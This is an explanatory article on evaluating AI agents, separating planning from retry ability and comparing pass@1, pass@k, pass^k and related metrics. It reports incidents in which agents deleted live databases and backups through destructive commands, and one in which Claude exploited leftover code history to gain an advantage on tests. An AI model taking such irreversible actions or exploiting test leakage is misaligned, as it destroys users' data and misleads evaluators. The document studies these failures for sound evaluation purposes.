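# Separating planning ability from retry ability in agent evaluation

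## Planning, retrying and one-shot success

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it act, observe the results and act again. Developers test agents by setting them tasks, such as fixing a bug or booking a flight, and counting how many they complete. An agent may complete a task because it predicted what its actions would do and chose well, or because the test let it try something, see it fail and try something else. Most published scores mix the two, including plain success rates and "time horizons", which express an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can handle, in human working time.

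Measuring planning and retry ability together does little harm when a failed attempt has no lasting consequences, but it matters when a mistake is permanent, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file. Anyone deciding whether to give an agent such work needs to know its one-shot success rate, which is how often it succeeds on the first run when it can neither undo nor repeat any consequential action.

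### One task, from instruction to score

Suppose a small website keeps its members' profiles in a database. One column holds members' optional descriptions of themselves, and its name is misspelled as `biograpy`. An agent is told to correct the name in both the database and the site's code without losing anyone's text. Programmers call such a change to a database's structure a migration.

The language model inside the agent only reads and produces text, so it cannot access a database by itself. The program around it, called the scaffold, passes it the instruction, executes the commands it writes and returns their output, round after round. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and scaffold together. The same model can therefore score differently in a scaffold that stops after five rounds than in one that stops after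 fifty.

Before the agent starts, the tester loads a fresh copy of the database and the code. This is called a reset, and it erases the effects of anything an earlier agent did. A run is everything from the reset to the final scored result. When the run ends, a verifier checks whether it succeeded. Here the verifier is a short script that checks for a column called `biography`, compares its contents with the original texts and runs the site's tests. Other tasks need a proof checker, a second model or a person as the verifier.

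The script does not check what the agent reports about its own work or the transcript, which records every command the agent issued. In Anthropic's example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Ignoring the transcript is common practice, and Anthropic advises in its guide that it is often better to grade "what the agent produced, not the path it took", because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not think of. The advice is sensible, but it means that an agent that plans correctly from the start gets the same score as one that makes mistakes and repairs them, if both end with the same database.

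### A new run, or another try inside the run

A tester can let an agent retry by starting a new run, with the environment reset and no memory of the failure carried over. The tester may count the task as solved if any of several runs succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, so pass@1 is the probability that a single run does. Anthropic describes a pass@1 of 50% as success on half the tasks at the "first try".

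An agent that succeeds on its "first try" may have tried many times within that run. A coding agent typically writes some code, runs the tests, reads the error message, then changes the code and tests it again. If the twelfth version passes and the agent submits it, the evaluator records one attempt and one success. Limiting an agent to one attempt therefore rules out new runs but still allows trial and error within the run.

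*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each run may last at most T rounds of interaction. Reporting pass@1 fixes k at 1 and leaves T at whatever the scaffold allows. T limits how much an agent can retry but doesn't measure how much it does, because the agent may use a round to make a failed edit, read a file, or make an edit that is correct on the first attempt.

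Some systems restore the environment and keep the agent's memory. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes an agent that returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues with information from its previous attempts. Restoring the environment is necessary because correcting what an agent believes does not undo what its earlier actions changed, as *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) notes. The rewind comes before the final scored result, so it counts as a retry inside the run. A supposedly fresh run can also benefit from earlier runs by accident. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history of code changes left by previous runs.

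### Planning as prediction before action

For evaluation purposes, planning means choosing actions by predicting their consequences before taking them. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) presents an agent that learns to play games and plans explicitly. For each possible move, the model writes down a forecast of the next state and the immediate reward, and the agent weighs these forecasts before it moves.

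Models may also plan without writing anything down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for internal representations of an upcoming word that also shape the words before it, as when a model chooses "an" over "a" because "accountant" will follow. They found that this ability grows with model size, though even their larger models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. The definition above concerns only whether an agent's choice of action depended on a prediction of the result, not how the model does this internally.

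A drawback of defining planning by its function is that a tester has to infer it from behavior. An agent that renames columns safely out of habit will pass the migration task, and so will an agent that worked out what an unsafe rename would do. To tell them apart, the tester has to change the task so that the habit leads to the wrong answer.

### Gathering information without committing to anything

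An agent can plan without predicting everything from the instruction alone. It can list the tables, count the rows and read the logs without changing the database. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the outside world. An action that changes nothing outside never needs undoing, although the agent can't recover the time and computation it used. Some other actions have effects that the agent can undo exactly. An action is irreversible if no compensation for it exists or if compensating would take too many resources. *POLAR* (2026) restates a similar test from classical planning theory, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. Reading a log passes this test because it changes nothing in the database, but dropping a table that has no backup fails because no later command can restore the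 rows.

A fair test of one-shot success therefore lets the agent inspect the system as much as a careful professional would, since a test that forbade reading would mostly measure guessing. The test should also allow rehearsal on a copy. An agent that runs a migration on a duplicate of the database and studies the damage has used trial and error on the duplicate, but has only gathered information about the live system. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, announces such a service from Prisma, a maker of database tools, which would try each migration on an isolated duplicate and report what happened.

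But an agent has to know which of its commands only read data. In July 2026 a developer reported that a Claude Opus 5 agent had run `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a database's structure. The comparison needs a disposable "shadow" database, which Prisma wipes at the start. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent supplied the address of the live database as the shadow, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. A Russian trade-press account, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), adds that the agent stopped to check for damage within minutes of running the command, then told the developer that the database was gone and that the fault was its own. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

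### Two agents with the same score

The misspelled column is a small example of the difference. It comes from *Customizing migrations*, part of Prisma's manual for version 6 of its toolkit, which can write migrations automatically. When a programmer renames a field, the toolkit by default creates a column with the new name and drops the old one, along with its data. To avoid this, the manual recommends generating the migration as a draft, reading it, and replacing the drop and add commands with a single `RENAME COLUMN` command before applying it.

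Agent A does this. It generates the draft, sees `DROP COLUMN`, works out that this would delete the members' texts, and edits the file. Then it applies the migration once.

Agent B applies the default migration straight away. It opens a profile page to check the result, finds the text missing, and looks for the cause. It then restores the database snapshot that the tester took before the run, rewrites the migration with `RENAME COLUMN`, and applies it.

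Both databases end up identical, and the verifier passes both. If each agent behaves the same way in a hundred runs, each has a pass@1 of 100%. If the tester then removes the snapshot and changes nothing else, agent A still succeeds every time, but agent B empties the column, notices, finds nothing to restore and fails every time. The original score did not show this difference because it measured agent B and the snapshot together.

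Agent B's failure does not necessarily mean that it could not foresee the loss. When a snapshot is available, trying first and thinking afterwards can be quicker, and a sensible agent might choose to work that way. If the tester removes the snapshot without telling the agent, a low score may show only that the agent relied on a snapshot it had reason to expect. The test measures whether the agent can plan when it has to if the tester announces the removal.

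Snapshots can be missing in real deployments too. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, who writes as alexeyondata, describes how a Claude Code agent tried to remove some duplicate cloud resources in February 2026. It used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes such resources according to a file recording what exists. The agent had unpacked an old archive, which replaced the current file with one that described a live course platform. Its `terraform destroy` command then deleted the platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with the automated snapshots. Staff at Amazon's cloud service found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later, but the agent itself had no way to reverse the deletion. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*,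 reports a similar case from April, in which an agent deleted the live data of the company PocketOS together with the backups.

Training can also make a model work more like agent B. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The researchers placed both versions in identical situations, sampled 16 next actions from each and graded the actions. The trained version chose better than the untrained one in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a grid-navigation game. When the researchers inserted a wrong action first, it chose better in 67.3% and 65.7%. It also finished the task more often after the inserted error, in 38.5% of coding cases against 22.9% for the untrained version, and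 in 51.3% against 38.6% in the game. The evidence covers one small model on the two tasks where the researchers could grade single steps reliably. In those tests, training improved the model's recovery from errors without generally improving its choice of the next step.

### When one chance is all there is

An agent cannot recall an email once a customer has read it, and it may not be able to recover a mistaken payment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes average success rates for counting a harmless formatting error and the deletion of files equally, as one failure each. Someone using an agent to cause harm may also get only one attempt. A fraudulent transfer that sets off a bank's alarm may end the scheme, so an agent that succeeds in one test run out of twenty is less dangerous in that setting than its best result suggests. If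 the fraudster can rehearse on a private copy of the bank's software, the best result of the twenty becomes the more relevant figure.

Most work permits retries, though, and a score for that work should include them. Programmers seldom write correct code the first time, and employers pay for the program that finally works. Recovering from a failure takes skill, because the agent has to notice that something went wrong, find the cause and choose a different action. It is also the only defense against unpredictable events, such as a server that stops responding. Although Rabanser and colleagues are concerned with severe failures, they count retrying after a tool error as a sign of a robust agent.

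Data on actual use support this view. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's public interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, all the traffic came from Anthropic's customers, and software engineering made up nearly half of it. The 0.8% is also a share of actions, not jobs. If irreversible actions were spread evenly and independently, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower that chance, but the share of jobs with an irreversible action could still be well above 0.8%.

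Madden extends the case for retries by calling catastrophic deletions "tool failures" that should be fixed with software that has no command for wiping a database. Prisma sells such software, but the argument does not depend on that. A snapshot costs little and makes agent B as good as agent A, but only if the snapshot survives the mistake. Grigorev had nightly snapshots, but has since moved extra backups outside Terraform's control and now runs every destructive command by hand.

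## Choosing between pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

An agent can also pass a test by luck. Language models pick their words partly at random, so an agent that renames the misspelled column correctly in one run may lose the data in the next, even from the same starting database. Evaluators therefore run each task several times. Besides pass@1, they can report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed.

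If an agent's runs on a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

An agent with an 80% chance of succeeding on each run has a pass@8 above 99.99% and a pass^8 of 16.8%. Neither figure means much without k, because pass@k rises and pass^k falls as k grows.

### From code generation to customer service

Pass@k comes from research on code generation. *PythonSaga* (2024) traces it to Kulal and colleagues, who in 2019 counted a programming problem as solved if at least one of k generated programs passed all its tests. The metric suits a programmer who can generate a hundred candidates, test them automatically and throw away the failures. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues kept the metric and introduced a better way to estimate it, which later studies of agents adopted.

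A customer-service agent cannot discard a failed attempt, because the attempt has already affected a customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure how reliably such agents behave. A second language model plays the customer, the agent has to follow a written policy, and the verifier compares the final database with the correct one. According to *CAST* (2026), the retail part has 115 tasks, such as cancellations, returns and changes of address. The agent gets 15 tools, 7 of which change records. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%.

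### Two agents with a pass@1 of 50%

Suppose an erratic agent succeeds half the time on every task in a test, while a selective agent always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Selective agent | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The erratic agent has a 0.4% chance of failing a task eight times in a row, and the same chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The selective agent gets the same result on a given task every time. Rabanser and colleagues prefer the selective kind of agent for deployment because its developers can find out which tasks it fails, then either fix the failures or keep the agent away from those tasks.

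That advantage depends on knowing which tasks those are. On a single job drawn at random, both agents have a 50% chance, despite the selective agent's higher pass^8. The higher score doesn't help with a series of different jobs either, because pass^k measures repeated attempts at the same task. If someone draws eight jobs at random from a large pool of such tasks, each agent has a 0.4% chance of completing all eight.

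Evaluators compute pass^k for each task and then average over tasks, so it can't be calculated from the overall pass@1. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites GPT-4o's retail results as 61% on a single run and 25% for eight successes out of eight. It labels the second figure "pass@8", which normally means at least one success in eight runs. Raising 61% to the eighth power gives only 1.9%. The reported figure is much higher because GPT-4o succeeded almost every time on some tasks and seldom on others. Khanal and colleagues note that the power formula holds only if runs are independent and have the same chance of success.

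### Estimating the metrics from a limited number of runs

A tester never sees p, only the number of successes c in n runs. The standard estimators are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. Among all possible groups of k runs out of the n, the pass@k estimate is the share with at least one success, and the pass^k estimate is the share in which every run succeeded. Each group is a fair sample of what k independent runs would do, so the estimators are unbiased, meaning they give the right answer on average over many repetitions of the experiment.

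A single estimate can still be far off. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs on one task. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs from the ten includes all eight successes, so the estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The simpler method of raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives 16.8%.

If the agent's true chance of success per run is 80%, the true pass^8 is 16.8%, the same as the shortcut's estimate. But a tester who repeated the ten runs would often see a different count. The agent would succeed ten times in 10.7% of experiments, for an estimate of 100%. It would succeed nine times in 26.8% of them, for an estimate of 20%, and eight times in 30.2%, for an estimate of 2.2%. In the remaining 32.2%, it would succeed less often and the estimate would be zero. These estimates average exactly 16.8%, the true value. The shortcut averages 28.7%, because a count above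 eight raises the eighth power by more than a count equally far below eight lowers it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that the shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k.

The two methods converge as the number of runs grows:

| Runs | Successes | Estimated pass^8 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 20 | 16 | 10.2% | 16.8% |
| 40 | 32 | 13.7% | 16.8% |
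| 100 | 80 | 15.6% | 16.8% |

The estimators need at least k runs per task, and with exactly k runs they can only return 0% or 100% for a task. A claim about a single task needs many times k runs. If the task's true success rate is 80%, the estimated pass^8 has a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points with 10 runs and 7 with 100. A benchmark average needs fewer runs per task. With 500 such tasks and 10 runs each, its standard deviation is only 1.3 points, because averaging largely cancels the individual errors, but it does not remove the shortcut's bias.

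### Coding agents run ten times

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, used the unbiased estimators on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. They ran every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on each task, for 60,000 runs in all. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

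In a minimal scaffold called nano-agent, the model Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. In a typical set of five runs, it therefore solved 49.1% of the tasks every time, 27.1% only some of the time and 23.8% never. An agent with a 63.5% chance of solving each task in any run would have had a pass@5 of 99.4% and a pass^5 of 10.3%. Devstral-2 was thus much closer to an agent that always solves some tasks and never solves the others. DeepSWE-preview, a weaker model, depended more on chance. In the R2E-Gym scaffold, it had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so 37.4% of tasks had mixed results.

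Setting the temperature to zero should make a model always choose its most probable continuation, but the runs still differed. In one pair, Qwen3-32B had to make a class in the Django web framework easier to loop over. Its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), but then it wrote "search" in the first run and "check" in the second. In the first run, it went straight to one file and inserted the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

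Scores depend on the scaffold as well as on luck. Extra runs helped most for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero, where its score rose 24.9 points, from 35.4% with one run to 60.3% with five. In nano-agent at the same temperature, it solved 63.8% with one run. Someone who saw only the R2E-Gym scores might conclude that the model needed several tries, when a different scaffold would have helped more.

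Most published scores come from one run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues found that such scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs of the same agent, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. The problem is in how developers estimate pass@1, and they can fix it by running each task more times.

### Rankings that change with the metric

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran more repetitions on customer-service tasks similar to those in τ-bench. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks at five fictional companies, including a hotel chain, a car insurer and an online bank. A simulated user makes a request, often incomplete, and the agent must ask for what is missing, follow the company's policy and update the records. The verifier rejects wrong, missing and extra changes. Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times, with the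 database reset before each run.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as published | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 7.5% |

The last two columns differ for most models because Li and colleagues chose the shortcut for pass^20. With 20 runs, the unbiased estimator gives a task no credit unless all 20 succeed, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. The shortcut gives a task with 19 successes a score of 35.8%. The choice is defensible for comparing models, but Kimi-K3's score of 17.6% is about four points higher than the share of tasks it completed every time.

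GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 score within a point of each other on pass@1, but GPT-6 Astra is much more consistent across runs. It passed 231 tasks in every run, failed 147 in every run, and had mixed results on 129. Kimi-K3 passed 68 in every run, failed 31 in every run, and had mixed results on 408. Claude Opus 5 ranks first of the 18 models on pass@1 and pass^20 but ninth on pass@20, where Kimi-K3 is first.

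Kimi-K3's 93.9% would be useful to a developer looking for successful examples to train on, but much less useful to the hotel chain. Across 12 of the models, 43.3% of failed runs left at least one change in the records that the task did not call for, such as a duplicate entry. The reset removed those changes before the next run, so they do not lower pass@20. At a real company, the wrong entries would still be there after a later run succeeded.

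### What makes runs differ

A large gap between pass@k and pass^k shows that success depends on something that varies from run to run, but this may not be the agent's skill. In Thinkingbox, for example, the simulated user words its answers differently each time, so the conversation also varies.

Unclear instructions have a similar effect, because an agent can interpret the same request in different sensible ways on different runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5 had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Some of this apparent unreliability came from the task instructions. When the researchers rewrote them to spell out what the verifier would check, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 61.2% to 67.3%.

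The same researchers tested whether sticking to one plan makes an agent more consistent. They turned off random sampling in three smaller models and had each model reuse a single written plan in every run of a task. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.8% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 16.9% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 21.9% for a Qwen model. A fixed plan can be wrong, or too vague to settle the details that success depends on.

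Faults in the test itself also add up over many runs. If a network error spoils 1% of runs at random, a flawless agent has a pass^20 of only 82%, and Li and colleagues counted such errors as failures. If a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of bad runs at random, an agent that never succeeds has a pass@20 of 18%. With a wrong answer key, correct work fails every time, so the agent looks consistently incapable. An audit found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

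### Consistent success without foresight

None of the three metrics shows whether the agent foresaw what its actions would do. In the migration example, the careful agent A and the snapshot-dependent agent B both score 100% on pass@1, pass@8 and pass^8, although agent B always fails once the snapshot is gone. Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass^k as a pessimistic bound on an agent's capabilities, but this holds only as long as the agent keeps every means of recovery it had in the test.

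A low pass^k does not prove poor planning either. An agent may predict the effects of its commands perfectly and still fail half its runs because it has to guess which of two things the user meant.

Pass@1 comes closest to measuring one-shot success, but it still allows trial and error within a run. To make it measure one-shot success, the tester has to change the environment so that the agent can neither undo nor repeat a consequential action. The tester can still reset the environment between runs and test the agent twenty times, because those resets only help estimate the probability of success. The user of a deployed agent has one database and gets one run, so the relevant result is the average over the twenty runs rather than the best of them.

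### Reliability measures that bear on one-shot success

Rabanser and colleagues go beyond success rates by measuring four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics. They apply these metrics to 15 models on the cleaned τ-bench tasks and on GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and files.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare or record |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions and costs across five runs of a task |
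| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and whether it is higher for successes than for failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how severe the violations are |

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, and outcome consistency stayed low. The metric for outcome consistency averages (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the observed success rate on a task. The squared term is 1 for a task that the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 for one that it passes half the time. The selective agent would score 1, as would an agent that failed everything. With only five runs, the erratic agent would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs cannot split evenly and sometimes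 split four to one or five to none. Like pass^k, the metric doesn't measure how the agent reached its results.

Robustness to faults mostly concerns retry ability. The researchers made tools fail with 20% probability, and an agent did well if it tried again or found another way. Repeating a failed search is harmless, but an agent that repeats a payment after a timeout may pay twice if the first payment went through.

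Safety is the metric most directly relevant to mistakes that an agent cannot undo. A language model checks the transcript of each run against a list of rules, which might include a ban on destructive operations. Agent B breaks that rule when it drops the column, even though it later restores the data and passes the verifier, while agent A does not break it. The metric can therefore distinguish the two agents even with the snapshot still in place, if the tester thought to include the rule and the judging model applies it correctly.

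The combined safety score is less helpful. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, which count 0.25 if minor, 0.5 if medium and 1 if severe. An agent with one severe violation in 100 tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent with four minor ones. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average because averaging hides rare disasters, and they advise treating any decline in it as a hard limit. For irreversible actions, the count of severe violations is more informative than the score.

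Predictability could prevent such violations if an agent that expected to fail handed the job to a person before acting. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, has improved noticeably in recent models. But the researchers asked each agent for its confidence after it had finished the task, too late to prevent damage such as a deleted table. A test of one-shot success would have to ask before the first consequential action.

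## Attempt budgets and feedback inside a run

A single run of a coding agent usually contains many attempts. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 7,745 public transcripts of agents fixing bugs from SWE-bench. The agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average, from 2.0 times for GPT-5.2 in one scaffold to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in another. About 42% of the test runs failed. Some of those failures were deliberate, since agents often reproduce a bug before they fix it, but others showed the agent that its latest change was wrong.

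### What an attempt budget contains

An attempt budget covers all the resources an agent is allowed to use on a task. Increasing any part of the budget can raise the agent's score even if the agent gets no better at predicting what its actions will do.

| Part of the budget | How a larger allowance can raise the score |
|---|---|
| Runs | An agent that succeeds in 20% of runs has a 67% chance of at least one success in five |
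| Turns | The agent can make a bad edit, read the error message and make another edit |
| Tokens | The agent can write more candidate solutions and keep more of its failures in view |
| Time | An agent that works quickly can try many more variations per hour than a person |
| Test executions | Each test run shows whether the latest guess works |
| Submissions | If the verifier reports failures, an agent choosing blindly among four possible fixes passes 25% of the time with one submission and every time with four |

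An agent can also use tokens and time to plan. In the migration example, agent A used tokens to read the draft and work out what `DROP COLUMN` would do. If a score rises with the token limit, the agent may have thought longer before acting or acted more often. A tester can tell which by raising the token limit while holding the number of consequential actions fixed.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) showed how unequal budgets distort comparisons. Its retry baseline called the same model again whenever the model's program failed the example tests supplied with the problem. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, simple baselines like this matched much more elaborate agents that cost more to run. Some of the benefit that seemed to come from those agents' designs therefore came from extra attempts.

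RE-Bench, also from 2024, compared agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks. The best agents outscored the experts when both had two hours, but fell slightly behind when both had eight. Agents could write and test a solution much faster than the experts could, so they got more attempts in the same time, but the experts made better use of the extra hours. The agents tested are now two years old, so the eight-hour result is weak evidence of how current agents would compare with experts.

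Evaluators have since paid more attention to the scaffold, the program around the model. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard project completed 21,730 runs across models, scaffolds and benchmarks in 2025, and that the results suggest changing the scaffold can matter about as much as changing the model.

### Varying runs and rounds separately

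*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* varies two parts of the budget independently: the number of runs, k, and the number of rounds in each run, T. The agent is a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a tool that searches ten paragraphs for each question. Measuring PASS@(k,T) takes four steps:

1. The tester allows the agent at most T searches before it must answer.
2. The agent attempts the question in 64 independent runs under that limit.
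3. The tester counts the correct answers and applies the standard pass@k estimator.
4. The tester changes T and repeats the process with 64 new runs.

The hardest questions in the test are "bridge" questions, such as the nationality of the director of a certain film. The agent has to find out who the director is before it can look up the nationality. On 100 such questions, the model had these results before any further training:

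| | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1.1% | 30.7% | 34.1% | 35.9% | 36.3% |
| k = 4 | 1.6% | 49.2% | 50.9% | 51.4% | 53.5% |
| k = 16 | 2.2% | 60.9% | 65.4% | 65.1% | 67.5% |
| k = 64 | 3.0% | 67.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 77.0% |

Moving down a column shows the effect of more independent runs, and moving along a row shows the effect of more contact with the environment. In the T = 0 column, the agent cannot search, so it answers from memory and the metric becomes ordinary pass@k. Sixty-four attempts from memory solve 3% of the questions, while one attempt with one search solves 30.7%, so repeated guessing cannot replace most of what contact with the environment adds.

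The model answered 67 of the 100 bridge questions with one search in at least one run, which contradicts the paper's argument that a single search can never be enough, however many runs the agent gets. The model may have already known half the answer, or its search may have returned the second paragraph directly, which is not unlikely with only ten to choose from.

A low score at T = 0 does not show poor planning, because the agent may lack a fact that planning can't supply, such as the nationality of a director it has never read about. Searching also changes nothing outside the agent, so a tester who wanted the metric to be closer to one-shot success would have to limit only the rounds that change things outside the agent.

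More rounds can also make an agent worse. In the paper's own results on "comparison" questions, where the agent can look up two things separately, the model's single-run success rate rose from 27.7% with one search to 31.6% with two, then fell to 18.6% with five. This contradicts the paper's claimed proof that PASS@(k,T) never falls as T grows because an agent can leave extra rounds unused. The proof assumes that an agent with five searches behaves like an agent with two until it has its answer, but an actual agent may keep searching when it should stop.

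### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

The paper introduced PASS@(k,T) to address a dispute about reinforcement learning. Developers often use it to train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, and this usually raises pass@1. In 2025 Yue and colleagues compared models trained this way with their base models. The trained models led at small k, but the base models caught up as k grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the models succeed more often on problems they could already solve but didn't teach them to solve new ones.

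Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, found a similar pattern on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 640 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning did not improve pass@k over the previous stage of training, and it left more problems unsolved. But each model solved some problems that another could not. Letting models run code raised pass@k, but with enough attempts the models without reinforcement learning again matched or overtook those with it.

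One reply is that pass@k gives too much credit to lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so an agent guessing at random would have a 47% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 640 attempts. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, and found that the trained models then kept their lead at large k. Deng and colleagues checked a random sample of outputs by hand and found that most of the correct answers were supported by valid reasoning. Pure guessing is therefore unlikely to explain their results, but a sample cannot rule it out for the hardest problems, where one lucky answer is enough for a problem to count as solved.

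*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* argues that the earlier result may not hold for agents that use tools. After reinforcement learning on 200 search questions, the small model solved 81 of the 100 bridge questions in at least one of 64 runs, up from 77 before training. Its single-run success rate fell from 36.3% to 33.5%. The paper concludes that the training gave the agent new abilities but made it slightly less reliable.

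The evidence for new abilities is weak. The trained model solved five bridge questions that the original did not, and failed one that the original solved. If each of those six questions had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not include, each model solved three that the other did not. A slightly earlier version of the trained model solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the original. Failing a question in all 64 runs also does not show that a model cannot solve it. A model that answers a question correctly in 1% of runs has about a 53% chance of failing all 64.

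The comparison between training methods is more convincing. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions solved only 73 bridge questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved 72 of those 73, plus nine that the copy missed.

The dispute matters less for one-shot success than it may seem. Someone who gets one run benefits if training raises the success rate on a task from 30% to 60%, even if the original model would have solved it at least once in 64 runs. The four extra bridge questions solved at k = 64 do not help that person if the single-run success rate falls.

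### Attempts that build on earlier failures

The runs in pass@k are independent. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a metric for attempts that build on earlier ones. The model submits a complete answer, and a verifier checks it. If the answer fails, the model receives its earlier answers and feedback on them, then tries again. Seq@K is the probability that it succeeds within K attempts.

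Yen and colleagues compared this with independent attempts on seven sets of tasks. The results below come from 30 tasks per set. AdvancedIF tests whether a model follows complex instructions, CLBench DKR tests reasoning with specialist knowledge, and HealthBench consists of conversations about health.

| Model and test | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Seq@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, AdvancedIF | 36.7% | 50.0% | 100% |
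| Gemini 3 Flash, AdvancedIF | 48.3% | 78.3% | 96.7% |
| Opus 4.7, CLBench DKR | 0% | 6.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2, CLBench DKR | 0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.2, HealthBench | 5.0% | 7.5% | 80.0% |

The Seq@5 figures are somewhat optimistic because Yen and colleagues report each model's score with the type of feedback that worked best for it on the same tasks. Even so, models often solve far more tasks in five attempts with feedback than in five without it.

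Much of that gain can come from what the feedback reveals about the grading. In CLBench DKR, graders check each answer against a list of requirements that the model does not see. Yen and colleagues measured how many of the requirements that a first answer had failed were met by the best later answer:

| What the model received after a failure | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
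| Its earlier answers and the fact that they failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that had not seen the requirements | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that had seen the requirements | 73.8% |

In this study, retrying helped only when someone who knew the requirements pointed the model towards them. Fifteen of the original 100 programming tasks are an extreme case, because their tests call a function whose name isn't in the instructions. A model can pass these tasks only by guessing the name or reading it in the feedback. Yen and colleagues left them out of their main comparisons.

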